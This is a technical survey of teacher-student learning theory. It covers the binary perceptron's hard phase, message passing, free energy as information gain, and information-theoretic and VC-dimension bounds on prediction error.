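The interaction between weights enters only through q and r. The optimal q is the overlap, written R above for the perceptron. For binary weights, ψ(r) = E ln cosh(r + √r·z) − r/2, and for the perceptron's labels, Ψ(q) = 2∫Dt Φ(γt) ln Φ(γt). With these two functions, the formula is the same as the one from the replica calculation.

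The proof, which doesn't use replicas, builds a family of learning problems indexed by a number t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the student faces the original problem. As t grows, the labels depend less on the random inputs and more on Gaussian variables, some known to the student and some unknown, and the student also observes each weight with less and less noise. At t = 1 the weights are decoupled, and the free entropy is a sum of the free entropies of scalar problems.

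The last step is to control how the free entropy changes along the interpolation path. Its derivative with respect to t contains a simple term, which supplies the −rq/2 of the formula, and a remainder that depends on how far the overlap deviates from a chosen function q(t). Earlier interpolation proofs fixed the path in advance. Barbier and colleagues let it adapt by setting q(t) equal to the model's average overlap at each t, which requires solving a differential equation. They also give the student a tiny amount of extra information about the teacher, too little to change the limit, which forces the overlap to concentrate around its average and makes the remainder vanish. A constant r(t) then gives a lower bound on the free entropy, a second choice gives an upper bound, and the two bounds coincide.

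The proof relies on the Nishimori identity at several points, so the theorem does not cover mismatched students. For matched students, it established the overlap and the optimal prediction error at almost every α. It also proved the binary perceptron's jump, which had been predicted around 1990, and made it possible to determine exactly where a fast algorithm falls short of the optimum.

### Message passing and state evolution

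Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm that estimates the posterior mean in a series of cheap steps, without summing over all the candidate teachers. For each weight it keeps a current estimate and a variance, and each round works as follows:

1. From the current weight estimates, compute the expected field of each training example. Subtract a correction for the fact that this example has already influenced those estimates.
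2. Compare the expected field with the actual label, and compute how far and in which direction the label suggests moving it.
3. Add up these suggestions for each weight. The sum behaves like one noisy measurement of the weight.
4. Combine the measurement with the prior. For binary weights, the new estimate is the hyperbolic tangent of the measurement times its precision, a number between −1 and 1.

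Each round costs about as much as multiplying the table of inputs by a vector twice.

The algorithm's accuracy is predictable in advance. In the limit of large N, its overlap with the teacher follows a recursion called state evolution, which for the binary perceptron is

r = α/(π√(1 − q)) · ∫Dt exp(−qt²/2)/Φ(√q·t),  then  q = E tanh(r + √r·z),

repeated with the new q. The points where this recursion comes to rest are exactly the stationary points of the free-entropy formula. Message passing starts with no knowledge of the teacher, at q = 0, and climbs until it reaches the first such point. If that point is the highest maximum, the algorithm is as good as the Bayes-optimal student.

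For α = 1.4, the recursion starts at 0, moves to 0.51, 0.65 and 0.71, and stops at about 0.79, where the error rate is 15%. But 1.4 is above 1.245, so the teacher is the only rule that fits the data, and a search through all 2ᴺ candidates would find it and make no errors. Message passing is stuck at the lower maximum, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. This maximum disappears at α ≈ 1.493, and for larger α the recursion climbs to 1.

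Barbier and colleagues call the interval between the two thresholds the hard phase. Message passing reaches the optimal error outside this interval. Earlier replica work had found the point 1.493 but had given it no algorithmic meaning, and other work had suggested that sampling methods would fail up to about 1.628.

Some teachers have no hard phase. If some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the optimal error of the perceptron falls smoothly as α grows, and message passing reaches it at every α. In the experiments of Barbier and colleagues, carefully tuned logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such classifiers, also came very close to the optimal error. With binary weights, logistic regression didn't reach perfect generalisation anywhere near α = 1.493.

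### Teachers that hide their direction

The symmetric-door teacher is harder. It has binary weights and labels an input yes when the absolute value of the field w·x/√N exceeds K, and no otherwise. With K ≈ 0.6745 the two labels are equally common. Replacing w by −w changes no label, so the labels can determine the teacher only up to its overall sign.

For this rule, Barbier and colleagues find the information threshold at exactly α = 1, the lowest value a counting argument allows. Below it, even the Bayes-optimal student has zero overlap with the teacher and predicts labels no better than guessing, so each label gives a full bit of information. At α = 1 the labels give enough bits to determine the teacher, and the error falls from 50% to zero.

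Message passing finds the teacher only above α ≈ 1.566. Up to α = 1.36, the point q = 0 is stable, so a small chance overlap with the teacher shrinks back to zero and the algorithm does no better than guessing. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, which was not given the form of the rule, learned it only approximately, using far more examples and many more iterations.

Benedetti and colleagues construct rules for which the gap is arbitrarily wide. One of them, the reversed wedge, is the perceptron with its answer flipped whenever the field is smaller than γ in absolute value. In general, the average of the inputs with a yes label points towards the teacher, and the Hebb rule relies on this. At γ = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, the flipped and unflipped parts cancel, so the average carries no information about the teacher. The correlations between pairs of input components carry none either,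 and message passing can't beat guessing at any finite α. In simulations with 5,000 weights, the load at which message passing began to succeed followed the predicted curve, which rises without limit as γ approaches this value.

### Can a fast algorithm enter the hard phase?

Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm fails in the hard phase. Barbier and colleagues call this a formidable open problem and lean towards thinking that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing there. In 2025 Benedetti and colleagues still reported that, in general, no known efficient algorithm recovers the teacher below the point where the lower maximum disappears. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the binary teacher-student problem, but only outside the range of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. Below 1.245 examples per weight, solving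 the problem means finding any rule that fits the data, and above it only the teacher fits them.

For some other teachers, known algorithms outperform message passing. If each label is the parity of a few hidden bits, message passing fails over a wide range of loads, but Gaussian elimination finds the bits quickly. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) uses the LLL lattice algorithm to solve phase retrieval, where the label is the absolute value of w·x without noise, from fewer examples than message passing needs.

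These methods use exact equations, but a perceptron's label gives only an inequality, so there is no obvious way to apply them. They also work poorly with noise, which led *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) to suggest a narrower conjecture, that message passing may be optimal among efficient algorithms that tolerate noise.

Further evidence comes from low-degree polynomials, estimators that compute each unknown as a polynomial of limited degree in the data. They form a large class, so a proof that they all fail is informative. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) derives sharp thresholds for four estimation problems and presents them as independent support for predictions made with physics methods. *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) shows that the two approaches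 reach the same accuracy at recovering a vector from a noisy matrix built from it. Neither result is about the perceptron, so they make the conjecture more plausible but do not settle it.

Researchers have also studied the geometry of the solutions extensively, mostly for the storage problem, where the labels are random and there is no teacher. Almost every binary weight vector that fits such labels is isolated, meaning that a fixed fraction of its weights must change to reach another solution. Fast algorithms still find solutions at low loads, apparently because they reach rare, well-connected clusters. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, prove that an algorithm whose output changes little when its inputs change slightly finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If such an algorithm almost always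 finds some solution, the probability that this solution is isolated vanishes.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) shows that online algorithms, which see the input components one at a time and must fix each weight immediately, find an isolated solution with probability that goes to zero as N grows. This holds even with unlimited computing time.

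Isolation alone doesn't explain why the teacher is out of reach in the hard phase, because the teacher is isolated at every load, and above 1.493 message passing finds it. The labels help there because the teacher produced them, so the examples contain information about it that random labels lack. The theorems on isolated solutions don't cover labels produced by a teacher, and a proof for the hard phase would have to show why efficient algorithms can't use this information to find the teacher between 1.245 and 1.493.

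### Other replica predictions

Krauth and Mézard applied the replica method to the storage problem in 1989 and predicted that a binary perceptron can store random labels up to α ≈ 0.833. Proving this took far longer than proving the prediction for the matched student, because no teacher guarantees a solution and the Nishimori identity doesn't apply. Ding and Sun showed in 2019 that solutions exist below this value, and Huang showed in 2024 that none exist above it. Both results depended on numerical conditions, which others have since verified, according to Li and Schoenbach. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) studies the replica equations behind the threshold, since a proof requires that they have only one solution.

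*Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) proves the replica formula for single-layer students trained by minimising a cost function that may have many local minima, as long as replica symmetry holds. The proof combines message passing with an inequality for Gaussian processes, and it uses the physicists' stability condition to determine where the replica-symmetric formula applies.

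## Free energy as information gained from examples

The replica method computes the average of ln Z, and the learning curve then follows from the overlap R. The free energy −ln Z is also the total log loss of the Bayes-optimal student on the training labels when it must predict each label before seeing it.

To see this, write out the partition function:

Z = Σ_w P(w) ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) = P(y₁, …, y_m | x₁, …, x_m).

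Z is therefore the probability that the student gives the whole list of labels in advance. Any joint probability factors into successive conditional ones, so

−ln Z = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | xₜ, Dₜ₋₁),

where Dₜ₋₁ contains the first t − 1 examples. Each term is the log loss of the posterior predictive distribution on the next label. Haussler and Barron (1992), in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values*, point out that this holds for every individual sequence of labels, with no averaging.

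In the example of the four possible cuts, with one label in ten wrong, the first label was a 1 at x = 0.5. The student gave it a probability of ½, so the loss was 1 bit. At x = 0.3 the student then gives label 1 a probability of 0.46. If the label is 0, the loss is −log₂ 0.54 = 0.89 bits. The total loss is then 1.89 bits, which is −log₂ Z for Z = 0.27.

### From free energy to mutual information

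Now average over teachers and labels. A matched student's Z is the true probability of the labels, and the average of minus the logarithm of a true probability is an entropy. The average free energy is therefore the entropy of the labels given the inputs. (A mismatched student's average is larger, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

The mutual information between the teacher and the labels is this entropy minus the entropy that remains once the teacher is known. Given the teacher, only the noise is random, and it is independent from one label to the next. If h is the entropy of the noise in one label,

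E[−ln Z] = I(teacher; labels | inputs) + m·h.

When labels are flipped with probability ε, h is −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits, or 0.47 bits at ε = 0.1. Without label noise, h is zero and the average free energy equals the mutual information. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², h is ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats.

Haussler and Barron describe the noise term as the loss of an "omniscient scientist" who already knows the teacher. This scientist's average loss is m·h, and the Bayes-optimal student's average loss is higher by exactly the mutual information.

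### What one more label adds

Subtracting the average for m examples from the average for m + 1 gives the information gain from one more example:

gain = H(y | x, D) − h.

The first term is the Bayes-optimal student's expected log loss on the next label, and h is the loss of a predictor that knows the teacher. So the gain equals the minimum excess risk under log loss. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) defines this quantity for general losses.

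A label informs the student only to the extent that the student could not already predict it, so the same number measures both how much the student learns and how badly it predicts. With the symmetric-door teacher below α = 1, for example, a student gains a full bit from every label but can still only guess the next one. Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, prove that a similar phase exists when there are no labels and the student must find the one direction along which the inputs have an unusual variance. If that variance is half the variance in the other directions, even the Bayes-optimal student does no better, to leading order in N, than one that assumes all directions are alike until there are more than 4 inputs per dimension. They also simulated a student that picks the most probable direction and treats it as certain. With N = 100, it predicted worse than the student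 that assumes all directions are alike until there were about 7.5 inputs per dimension.

Haussler and colleagues prove that when inputs are drawn independently, the average gain never rises with m, because conditioning on one more example can't raise the average entropy of a new label. The gain can rise when the sequence of inputs is fixed. In the noiseless four-cut case, an input at 0.1 gives no information, since every cut labels it 0, but if the next input is at 0.5, it gives a full bit.

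If the teacher has finite entropy, the total information gained from examples cannot exceed it. For a binary perceptron with N weights, this limit is N bits, and the student jumps to perfect generalisation at α = 1.245, when the total gain reaches the limit. By that point, the labels have supplied an average of 0.80 bits each.

### Who found it

Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) brought these ideas into the statistical mechanics of neural networks. Haussler and colleagues credit them with bounding the probability of a mistake by the information gain. *Predictions and Generalization in Layered Networks*, a Bell Labs paper from April 1989, also studies learning through a statistical ensemble of networks with the same structure.

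Statisticians and information theorists already had much of the mathematics. Xu and Raginsky trace the equality between accumulated excess log loss and mutual information through data compression, sequential prediction, density estimation and supervised learning. In data compression, the excess is the extra bits a code uses because it must learn the source while encoding it. In *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (1996), Haussler and Opper credit Ibragimov and Hasminskii with early results on how this information grows for smooth models, and Clarke and Barron with a detailed analysis.

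### The gain for the three teachers

**Threshold.** A new input tells the student something only if it falls inside the version space, which happens with probability ℓ, the length of that interval. The probability of label 1 is then uniform on [0, 1], and the binary entropy averages ½ nat over that range. Since ℓ has mean 2/(m + 2), the gain is

1/(m + 2) nats = 1.443/(m + 2) bits,

or 0.120 bits at m = 10. Adding up the gains from the first ten labels gives ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/11 = 2.02 nats. The free energy gives the same result directly: without noise Z = ℓ, and the average of −ln ℓ after ten examples is 2.02 nats. The annealed approximation would take −ln of the average length instead, which is only 1.79 nats.

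**Linear teacher.** For large N, the student's prediction of the next label is a Gaussian with variance σ² + G, where G is its excess squared error. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

gain = ½ ln(1 + G/σ²) nats.

With σ² = 0.1 this is 0.95 nats at α = 0.5, 0.65 at α = 1 and 0.31 at α = 2.

For the perceptron, the student in the replica solution assigns a label probability Φ(γt), so the information gained from an example is the binary entropy of Φ(γt), averaged over the Gaussian variable t. This gain starts at one bit (0.69 nats) and falls to 0.51 nats at α = 1, 0.19 at α = 5 and 0.099 at α = 10. For large α it approaches 1/α nats.

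| Teacher | Parameters | Gain with many examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, no noise | 1 | 1/m nats |
| Perceptron, no noise | N | N/m nats |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | N | N/(2m) nats |

### Why a jump is worth twice as much

The factor of two between the perceptron and the linear teacher comes from how the label probabilities change when the teacher's parameters change slightly.

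For smooth models, Clarke and Barron found the accumulated information almost exactly. Suppose a model has d parameters and the true ones are w*. As Haussler and Opper give the result, the student's total excess log loss after m examples, in nats, is

(d/2) ln(m/(2πe)) + ½ ln det J(w*) − ln P(w*) + o(1).

J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the label probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as m grows. The formula holds when d stays fixed, J(w*) exists and is positive definite, w* is not on the edge of the parameter space, the prior is continuous and positive around w*, and some further regularity conditions are met. For the linear teacher with a single Gaussian weight of variance 1, averaging the formula over teachers gives ½ ln(m/σ²). That is 3.45 nats for 100 examples and σ² = 0.1, and the exact average agrees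 to two decimals. The average gain from each new example never rises with m, so if the total grows as (d/2) ln m, the gain must fall as d/(2m).

A more general argument also covers models with jumps. Haussler and Opper bound the total, averaged over teachers, from above and below by expressions of the form

−ln ∫ P(w) exp(−m·D(w*, w)) dw,

where D measures how different the label distributions of two teachers are. The upper bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the lower bound a relative of it that stays finite for more pairs of teachers. In both, the exponential removes teachers much farther from w* than D = 1/m. What remains is roughly the prior probability of a small region around w*. If the probability of the region D ≤ r shrinks as rᵏ, the total grows as k ln m and the gain falls as k/m. Opper and Haussler (1995) stated this as a universal law, in which the gain falls as d/m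 and d is a dimension defined by how small volumes scale with distance in the space of rules.

In a smooth model, D is proportional to the squared distance between the parameters. The region D ≤ r then has a radius proportional to √r and a volume proportional to r^(d/2), so the exponent is d/2. For noiseless thresholds, D grows linearly with the distance between the cuts, so the exponent is 1. For perceptrons, D grows linearly with the angle between the weight vectors, so the exponent is about N for large N.

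Doubling the number of examples halves the interval in which a threshold can lie, which gives one bit of information. In a smooth model, it shrinks the uncertainty about each parameter by only a factor of √2, which gives half a bit.

The faster rate can hold even when labels are noisy. If each label of a threshold teacher is wrong with probability ε, the divergence between two cuts s and t is |s − t|(1 − 2ε) ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is still linear in the distance, and the gain still falls as 1/m. But adding Gaussian noise to a perceptron's weighted sum before taking the sign makes the label probabilities change gradually across the boundary, and the smooth rate returns. Haussler and Opper also give an example without labels, in which observations start at an unknown point θ and follow an exponential distribution above it. The total information gain grows as ln m, twice as fast as for a smooth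 model with one parameter.

Definitions of dimension differ by the same factor of two. Baxter, in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, defines dimension using the prior probability of small balls in Hellinger distance, which is proportional to the square root of the divergence D for nearby smooth models. Under this definition, the total information from m examples is (dim/2) ln m, a smooth model with d parameters has dimension d, and a noiseless threshold has dimension 2. Baxter's proof requires the divergence to be at most a constant times the squared Hellinger distance. Noiseless rules violate this condition because the divergence between two rules is infinite if they can disagree on any example.

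For a finite set of teachers, the total information converges to the teacher's entropy instead of following any of these laws. Haussler and Opper show that the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. For the four cuts with ε = 0.1 and uniform inputs, they bound the gap after m examples by 3 · 0.92ᵐ nats, so after 100 examples the total is within about 0.001 bits of the full 2 bits.

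Clarke and Barron's expansion keeps d fixed, whereas physicists let N grow with m. The two approaches agree at large α. In *Unsupervised and supervised clustering*, Herschkowitz and Nadal found that the replica result for a smooth model in this limit matches half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information. Herschkowitz and Opper's rigorous bounds, with N taken to infinity first, give a total per parameter of ½ ln α for smooth models and ln α for models with a jump.

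### From information to squared error

So far the free energy has given a log loss. To get a squared error from it, one can differentiate with respect to the strength of the signal. Let a student observe

Y = √s · X + Z,

where Z is Gaussian noise of variance 1 and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, prove that, in nats,

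dI/ds = ½ · (minimum mean squared error in estimating X from Y).

This is the I-MMSE relation, which holds for any distribution of X and for vectors as well as single numbers. If X is Gaussian with variance 1, the information is ½ ln(1 + s) and the minimum error is 1/(1 + s).

The replica formula for the matched student contains one such problem for each weight, with signal-to-noise ratio r. The relation implies that the derivative of the single-weight term ψ(r) is half the overlap q that a student can reach on that weight. For binary weights, this gives q = E tanh(r + √r·z).

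For the linear teacher, X is the list of noiseless outputs at the m training inputs, and s = 1/σ². The average free energy minus the noise term m·h, which also depends on σ², has a derivative with respect to s equal to half the sum of the student's squared errors at the training inputs. At α = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the error per training input is 0.073. This is the variance e = Gσ²/(G + σ²) that remains after one label, where G is the excess prediction error. Solving for G gives back eσ²/(σ² − e) = 0.270.

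For other teachers, the labels may have no Gaussian noise to vary, so the theorist can instead give the student one additional measurement, √s times the teacher's output at a fresh input plus Gaussian noise. At s = 0 this measurement is pure noise, so the derivative of the information with respect to s is half the student's squared error on an input it has not seen. The argument works for any prior and any rule for the training labels. In the thermodynamic limit, the theorist adds a small number of measurements per weight so that their effect on the free energy per weight doesn't vanish.

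For the perceptron's field w·x/√N, the method gives a squared error of 1 − R. The overlap R then determines the error rates of the Gibbs and Bayes-optimal students.

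## Bounds on prediction error from information and from class size

Under log loss, the expected information gain from the next label equals the Bayes-optimal student's excess loss. Under zero-one loss, the gain gives upper and lower bounds on the error rate but doesn't determine it. These bounds hold for any class of rules and any number of examples, and deriving them requires neither the replica method nor the thermodynamic limit.

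### The main inequality

Take a matched student and noiseless yes-or-no labels. If the posterior probability of label 1 at a new input is p, the Bayes-optimal vote is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p) and the Gibbs student with probability 2p(1 − p). The label gives H₂(p) bits, where H₂ is the binary entropy. For every p,

min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ ½ H₂(p),

with equality at 0, ½ and 1. Averaging over teachers, training sets and inputs preserves the order. For a lower bound, let H₂⁻¹(q) be the number between 0 and ½ whose binary entropy is q. At each input the vote's error is H₂⁻¹ of the gain. Since H₂⁻¹ is a convex function, the average error is at least H₂⁻¹ of the average gain. Together these steps give what Haussler and colleagues call the main inequality:

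H₂⁻¹(gain) ≤ Bayes error ≤ Gibbs error ≤ ½ · gain, with the gain in bits.

For the threshold teacher after ten examples, the gain is 0.120 bits and the inequality reads

0.016 ≤ 0.042 ≤ 0.056 ≤ 0.060.

The upper bound is 8% above the Gibbs error at every m, because both are proportional to 1/(m + 2). For the spherical perceptron with many examples per weight, it is 15% above the Gibbs error. The lower bound is looser, and it loosens further as m grows. At m = 1,000 it is only a fifth of the Bayes error. This happens because the convexity step treats the student as equally unsure about every input, while a threshold student is certain about all inputs outside its version space.

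Adding up the inequality over the first m predictions gives a cumulative form. Let I_m be the total information gained from m labels, in bits. Then

m · H₂⁻¹(I_m/m) ≤ Bayes mistakes ≤ Gibbs mistakes ≤ ½ I_m.

For the threshold teacher and ten predictions, this is 0.51 ≤ 1.01 ≤ 1.35 ≤ 1.46 mistakes. If the class is finite, I_m can't exceed the logarithm of its size. A Gibbs student that redraws its rule after each label therefore makes at most 500 mistakes on average while learning a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights, however many labels it sees. Both forms hold for any fixed sequence of inputs, random or not.

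### From a prior to the VC dimension

Haussler and colleagues wanted to connect this average-case theory to worst-case theory, and they did so by removing the averages one at a time.

Teachers that give the same labels on a list of m inputs form a group. Averaged over teachers, the total information I_m is the entropy of the group probabilities, which is at most the logarithm of the number of groups. Each group corresponds to one labeling, so I_m is at most log₂ of the number of labelings the class can produce on these inputs, whatever the prior. Ten inputs have 11 possible threshold labelings, so the limit is 3.46 bits, compared with 2.91 bits for the uniform prior.

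To remove the average over inputs, they use the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all 2ᵈ ways. Sauer's lemma states that a class with VC dimension d produces at most

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ

labelings of m inputs, where the second step needs m ≥ d. The count therefore grows only as a power of m, not as 2ᵐ. Thresholds have d = 1 and reach the limit of m + 1 exactly. A perceptron with N weights has d = N. For any prior and any inputs, the expected number of mistakes in m predictions is thus at most (d/2) log₂(em/d).

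The error of the m-th prediction alone has a simple bound when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The gain never rises, so the last gain is at most the average one, and the error is at most (d/2m) log₂(em/d). The logarithm is unnecessary, and Haussler and colleagues remove it with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1990. The algorithm is given all m inputs and all labels except the last. It draws a graph with a node for each possible labeling of the m inputs and an edge between any two labelings that differ on a single input. If the known labels leave two possible labelings, an edge joins them. The algorithm gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the last label from the labeling the arrow points to. In a class of VC dimension d, the directions can be chosen so that at most d arrows leave any node. The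 true labeling then has at most d inputs on which the algorithm would err if that input came last. Since every input is equally likely to come last, the probability of a mistake is at most d/m. For thresholds, the labelings form a chain, and all the arrows can point the same way, so at most one leaves each node.

This guarantee holds for every teacher and so for the average under any prior. No student has a lower average error than the Bayes-optimal one, and the Gibbs student's error is at most twice the optimum. Hence

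Bayes error ≤ d/m and Gibbs error ≤ 2d/m

on the m-th prediction. For the spherical perceptron with many examples per weight, the exact values are 0.44d/m and 0.62d/m, so the general bounds are too high by factors of 2.3 and 3.2. Much of this is unavoidable in a bound for all priors. For perceptrons there are other priors and input distributions under which even the Bayes-optimal error is about d/(2m).

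Each of the three pessimistic assumptions behind the VC bounds has its own place in this argument:

| Assumption in VC theory | How the average-case theory relaxes it | Step that brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher is the hardest in its class | A prior on teachers | Replacing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of labelings |
| The inputs follow the hardest distribution | Bounds that depend on the actual inputs or their distribution | Sauer's lemma |
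| The student picks the worst rule that fits | Calculations for the Bayes-optimal and Gibbs students | None |

The third assumption never returns, so d/m and 2d/m apply to these two students and not to every student that fits the data.

The prior becomes useful again when the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for networks of unlimited size. Haussler and colleagues split such a class into subclasses with finite dimensions dᵢ and prior weights aᵢ. The expected number of mistakes on m examples is then roughly at most H + (Σ aᵢdᵢ) log₂ m, where H is the entropy of the weights in bits and Σ aᵢdᵢ is the effective dimension. If the dimensions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, then H is 2 bits and the effective dimension is 2.

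### Excess risk under other losses

With noisy labels, the quantity to bound is the minimum excess risk. Xu and Raginsky do this for a wide range of losses by way of log loss, for which it is the gain itself:

gain = I(w; y | x, D) ≤ I(w; labels | inputs)/m.

The right side is the average gain over the m labels in D. It is often easier to compute because it follows from the free energy, but it is larger than the left side. For the threshold teacher at m = 10, the left side is 0.083 nats and the right side is 0.202 nats. The ratio of the right side to the left grows as ln m.

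Other losses follow from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of K nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). Here the two distributions are those of the next label for someone who knows the teacher and for the student, and the average of K is the gain. Suppose all labels lie between −b and b. The means of the two distributions then differ by at most 2b√(K/2), and squaring this gives

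excess squared loss ≤ 2b² · gain.

Under zero-one loss, the probability of the best guess differs by at most √(K/2), so

excess error rate ≤ √(gain/2).

With threshold labels coded as ±½, the squared-loss bound at m = 10 is 0.042, while the exact value is 0.028. The zero-one bound is 0.204, while the exact value is 0.042. The square root in the zero-one bound makes it especially loose when the gain is small. For example, a smooth model with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples has a gain of only 0.005 nats, but its zero-one bound is still 5%.

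Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, removed the square root from the bound for realizable teachers and left open whether the same can be done for every bounded loss. For losses between 0 and b, their bound limits the student's total loss to twice that of a predictor that knows the teacher, plus 3b times the gain. In the example with 100 parameters, this bound is tighter than the square-root bound as long as noise causes errors less than 3.5% of the time.

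For realizable teachers, Xu and Raginsky improved this to b times the gain in bits. For the Gibbs student's error rate, a thought experiment shows why the bound holds. Two rules are drawn from the posterior, and a coin toss decides which is the teacher. An observer who knows both rules but not the result of the toss can learn it from the next label exactly when the rules disagree on the input. The label therefore gives, on average, as many bits about the coin as the probability of disagreement, which is the Gibbs student's error rate. It can't give more information about the coin than about the teacher, so the error rate is at most the gain. Haussler's bound is half as large for two labels, but Xu and Raginsky's also covers problems with many labels.

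More recent work replaces the gain with other measures of dependence. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) compares the best prediction from an observation with the best prediction from a degraded copy of it. Learning is a special case in which the training set is a degraded copy of the teacher. The paper's bounds use a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a limit. In its numerical examples, some members of the family give tighter bounds than mutual information.

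### Lower bounds from data compression

Information gain alone can't give a lower bound for every loss. Suppose the teacher sets the probability of label 1 to either 0.6 or 0.9. Labels help the student tell which probability is correct, so the gain is positive, but the best guess is 1 in both cases, so the excess error rate is zero from the start. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues therefore ask how much of the information matters to the loss.

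They use rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, which gives the smallest amount of information needed to describe a random quantity to within a given average error. Here the quantity is the teacher, and the error Δ is the excess loss of predictions based on the description. Call the required information rate(Δ). Whatever the student does, it can't know more about the teacher than its data contain, so an excess loss of Δ is possible only if

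rate(Δ) ≤ I(w; D).

For the linear teacher, describing the N Gaussian weights with a total squared error of Δ takes (N/2) ln(1/Δ) nats. The excess squared error G is therefore at least exp(−2I/N), where I is the information in the training set. For σ² = 0.1:

| α | Lower bound | Exact excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.0104 | 0.0110 |

The exact error is the arithmetic mean of σ²/(a + σ²) over the eigenvalues a of the input matrix, and the bound is their geometric mean. An ideal code would describe all directions of weight space equally well, but random inputs measure some directions better than others. The difference shrinks as α grows.

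For smooth models with p parameters and squared loss, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to p/m. The upper bound is also proportional to p/m, so the excess loss falls at that rate. The theorem requires the teachers' functions to form a convex set and different parameters to give different distributions. Neural networks violate the second condition, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

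In *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, Nokleby and Beirami (2021) treat noiseless labels and zero-one loss, assuming that rules with different parameters disagree on a share of inputs at least proportional to the distance between the parameters. Describing a threshold teacher's cut to within an average distance Δ takes at least ln(1/(2eΔ)) nats. Ten labels provide 2.02 nats, so the error rate is at least 0.024, closer to the true 0.042 than the main inequality's 0.016. For large m the bound falls as 0.28/m and the true error as 0.5/m, so they differ by a constant factor, not a logarithmic one.

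Nokleby and Beirami generally get a bound of order d/m when the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. The bound covers only students that predict with a single rule from the class, which the Bayes-optimal vote need not do. Overestimating the information in the data weakens a lower bound. For example, a perceptron with two weights has VC dimension 2 but only one relevant parameter, the angle of its weight vector, and the VC estimate gives a lower bound of order 1/m². When they calculate the information directly, they recover 1/m.

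Rate-distortion theory also gives upper bounds. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) uses it to bound the Bayes-optimal student's log loss from above and below. If a description of the teacher leaves an excess log loss of at most Δ per example, the student's total excess loss over m examples is at most rate(Δ) + mΔ. For a smooth model with d parameters, rate(Δ) grows as (d/2) ln(1/Δ), so the best choice is Δ = d/(2m). The total then grows as (d/2) ln m, as Clarke and Barron had found. The paper also applies the method to dependent data, including sequences that a transformer generates.

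### Information in the learned rule

Another family of bounds uses the information between the training set D and the rule h that the student learns from it. For zero-one loss, the expected gap between test error and training error is at most √(I(h; D)/(2m)), with the information in nats. This holds for every data distribution, with or without a teacher. Here more information weakens the guarantee, because a rule that depends strongly on its training set may have memorised it. If the student ignores its data, the information and the expected gap are both zero, but the test error may still be one half.

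In a teacher-student model, h depends on the teacher w only through the data, so the two kinds of information are related by

I(h; D) = I(h; w) + I(h; D | w).

I(h; w) measures the information h contains about the teacher, and I(h; D | w) measures the information h contains about the particular training set, given the teacher. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that I(h; D | w) can be large for deep networks, which can memorise their data. For a Gibbs student of a noiseless binary perceptron, it is close to zero above α = 1.245. There the student almost always learns the teacher exactly, so h carries the full N bits about w and hardly varies with the training set once the teacher is fixed.

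Bounds based on I(h; D) can fail on very simple problems. If a student must choose a threshold that fits all its examples, I(h; D) is arbitrarily large for some input distributions, although the VC dimension is 1. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Livni showing that, for some convex losses and data distributions, the information any sufficiently accurate student shares with its data grows with the dimension.

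Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed a remedy in 2020. In their setup, 2m examples are drawn in m pairs, and a coin toss decides which example of each pair goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information is the information h gives about the coin tosses to someone who can see all 2m examples, and it is at most m bits. According to a bound in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a student that makes no training errors has an expected error of at most this number of bits divided by m. Steinke and Zakynthinou found a suitable student for every class of VC dimension d, but its conditional mutual information grows as d log m, so the bound again has an extra logarithm.

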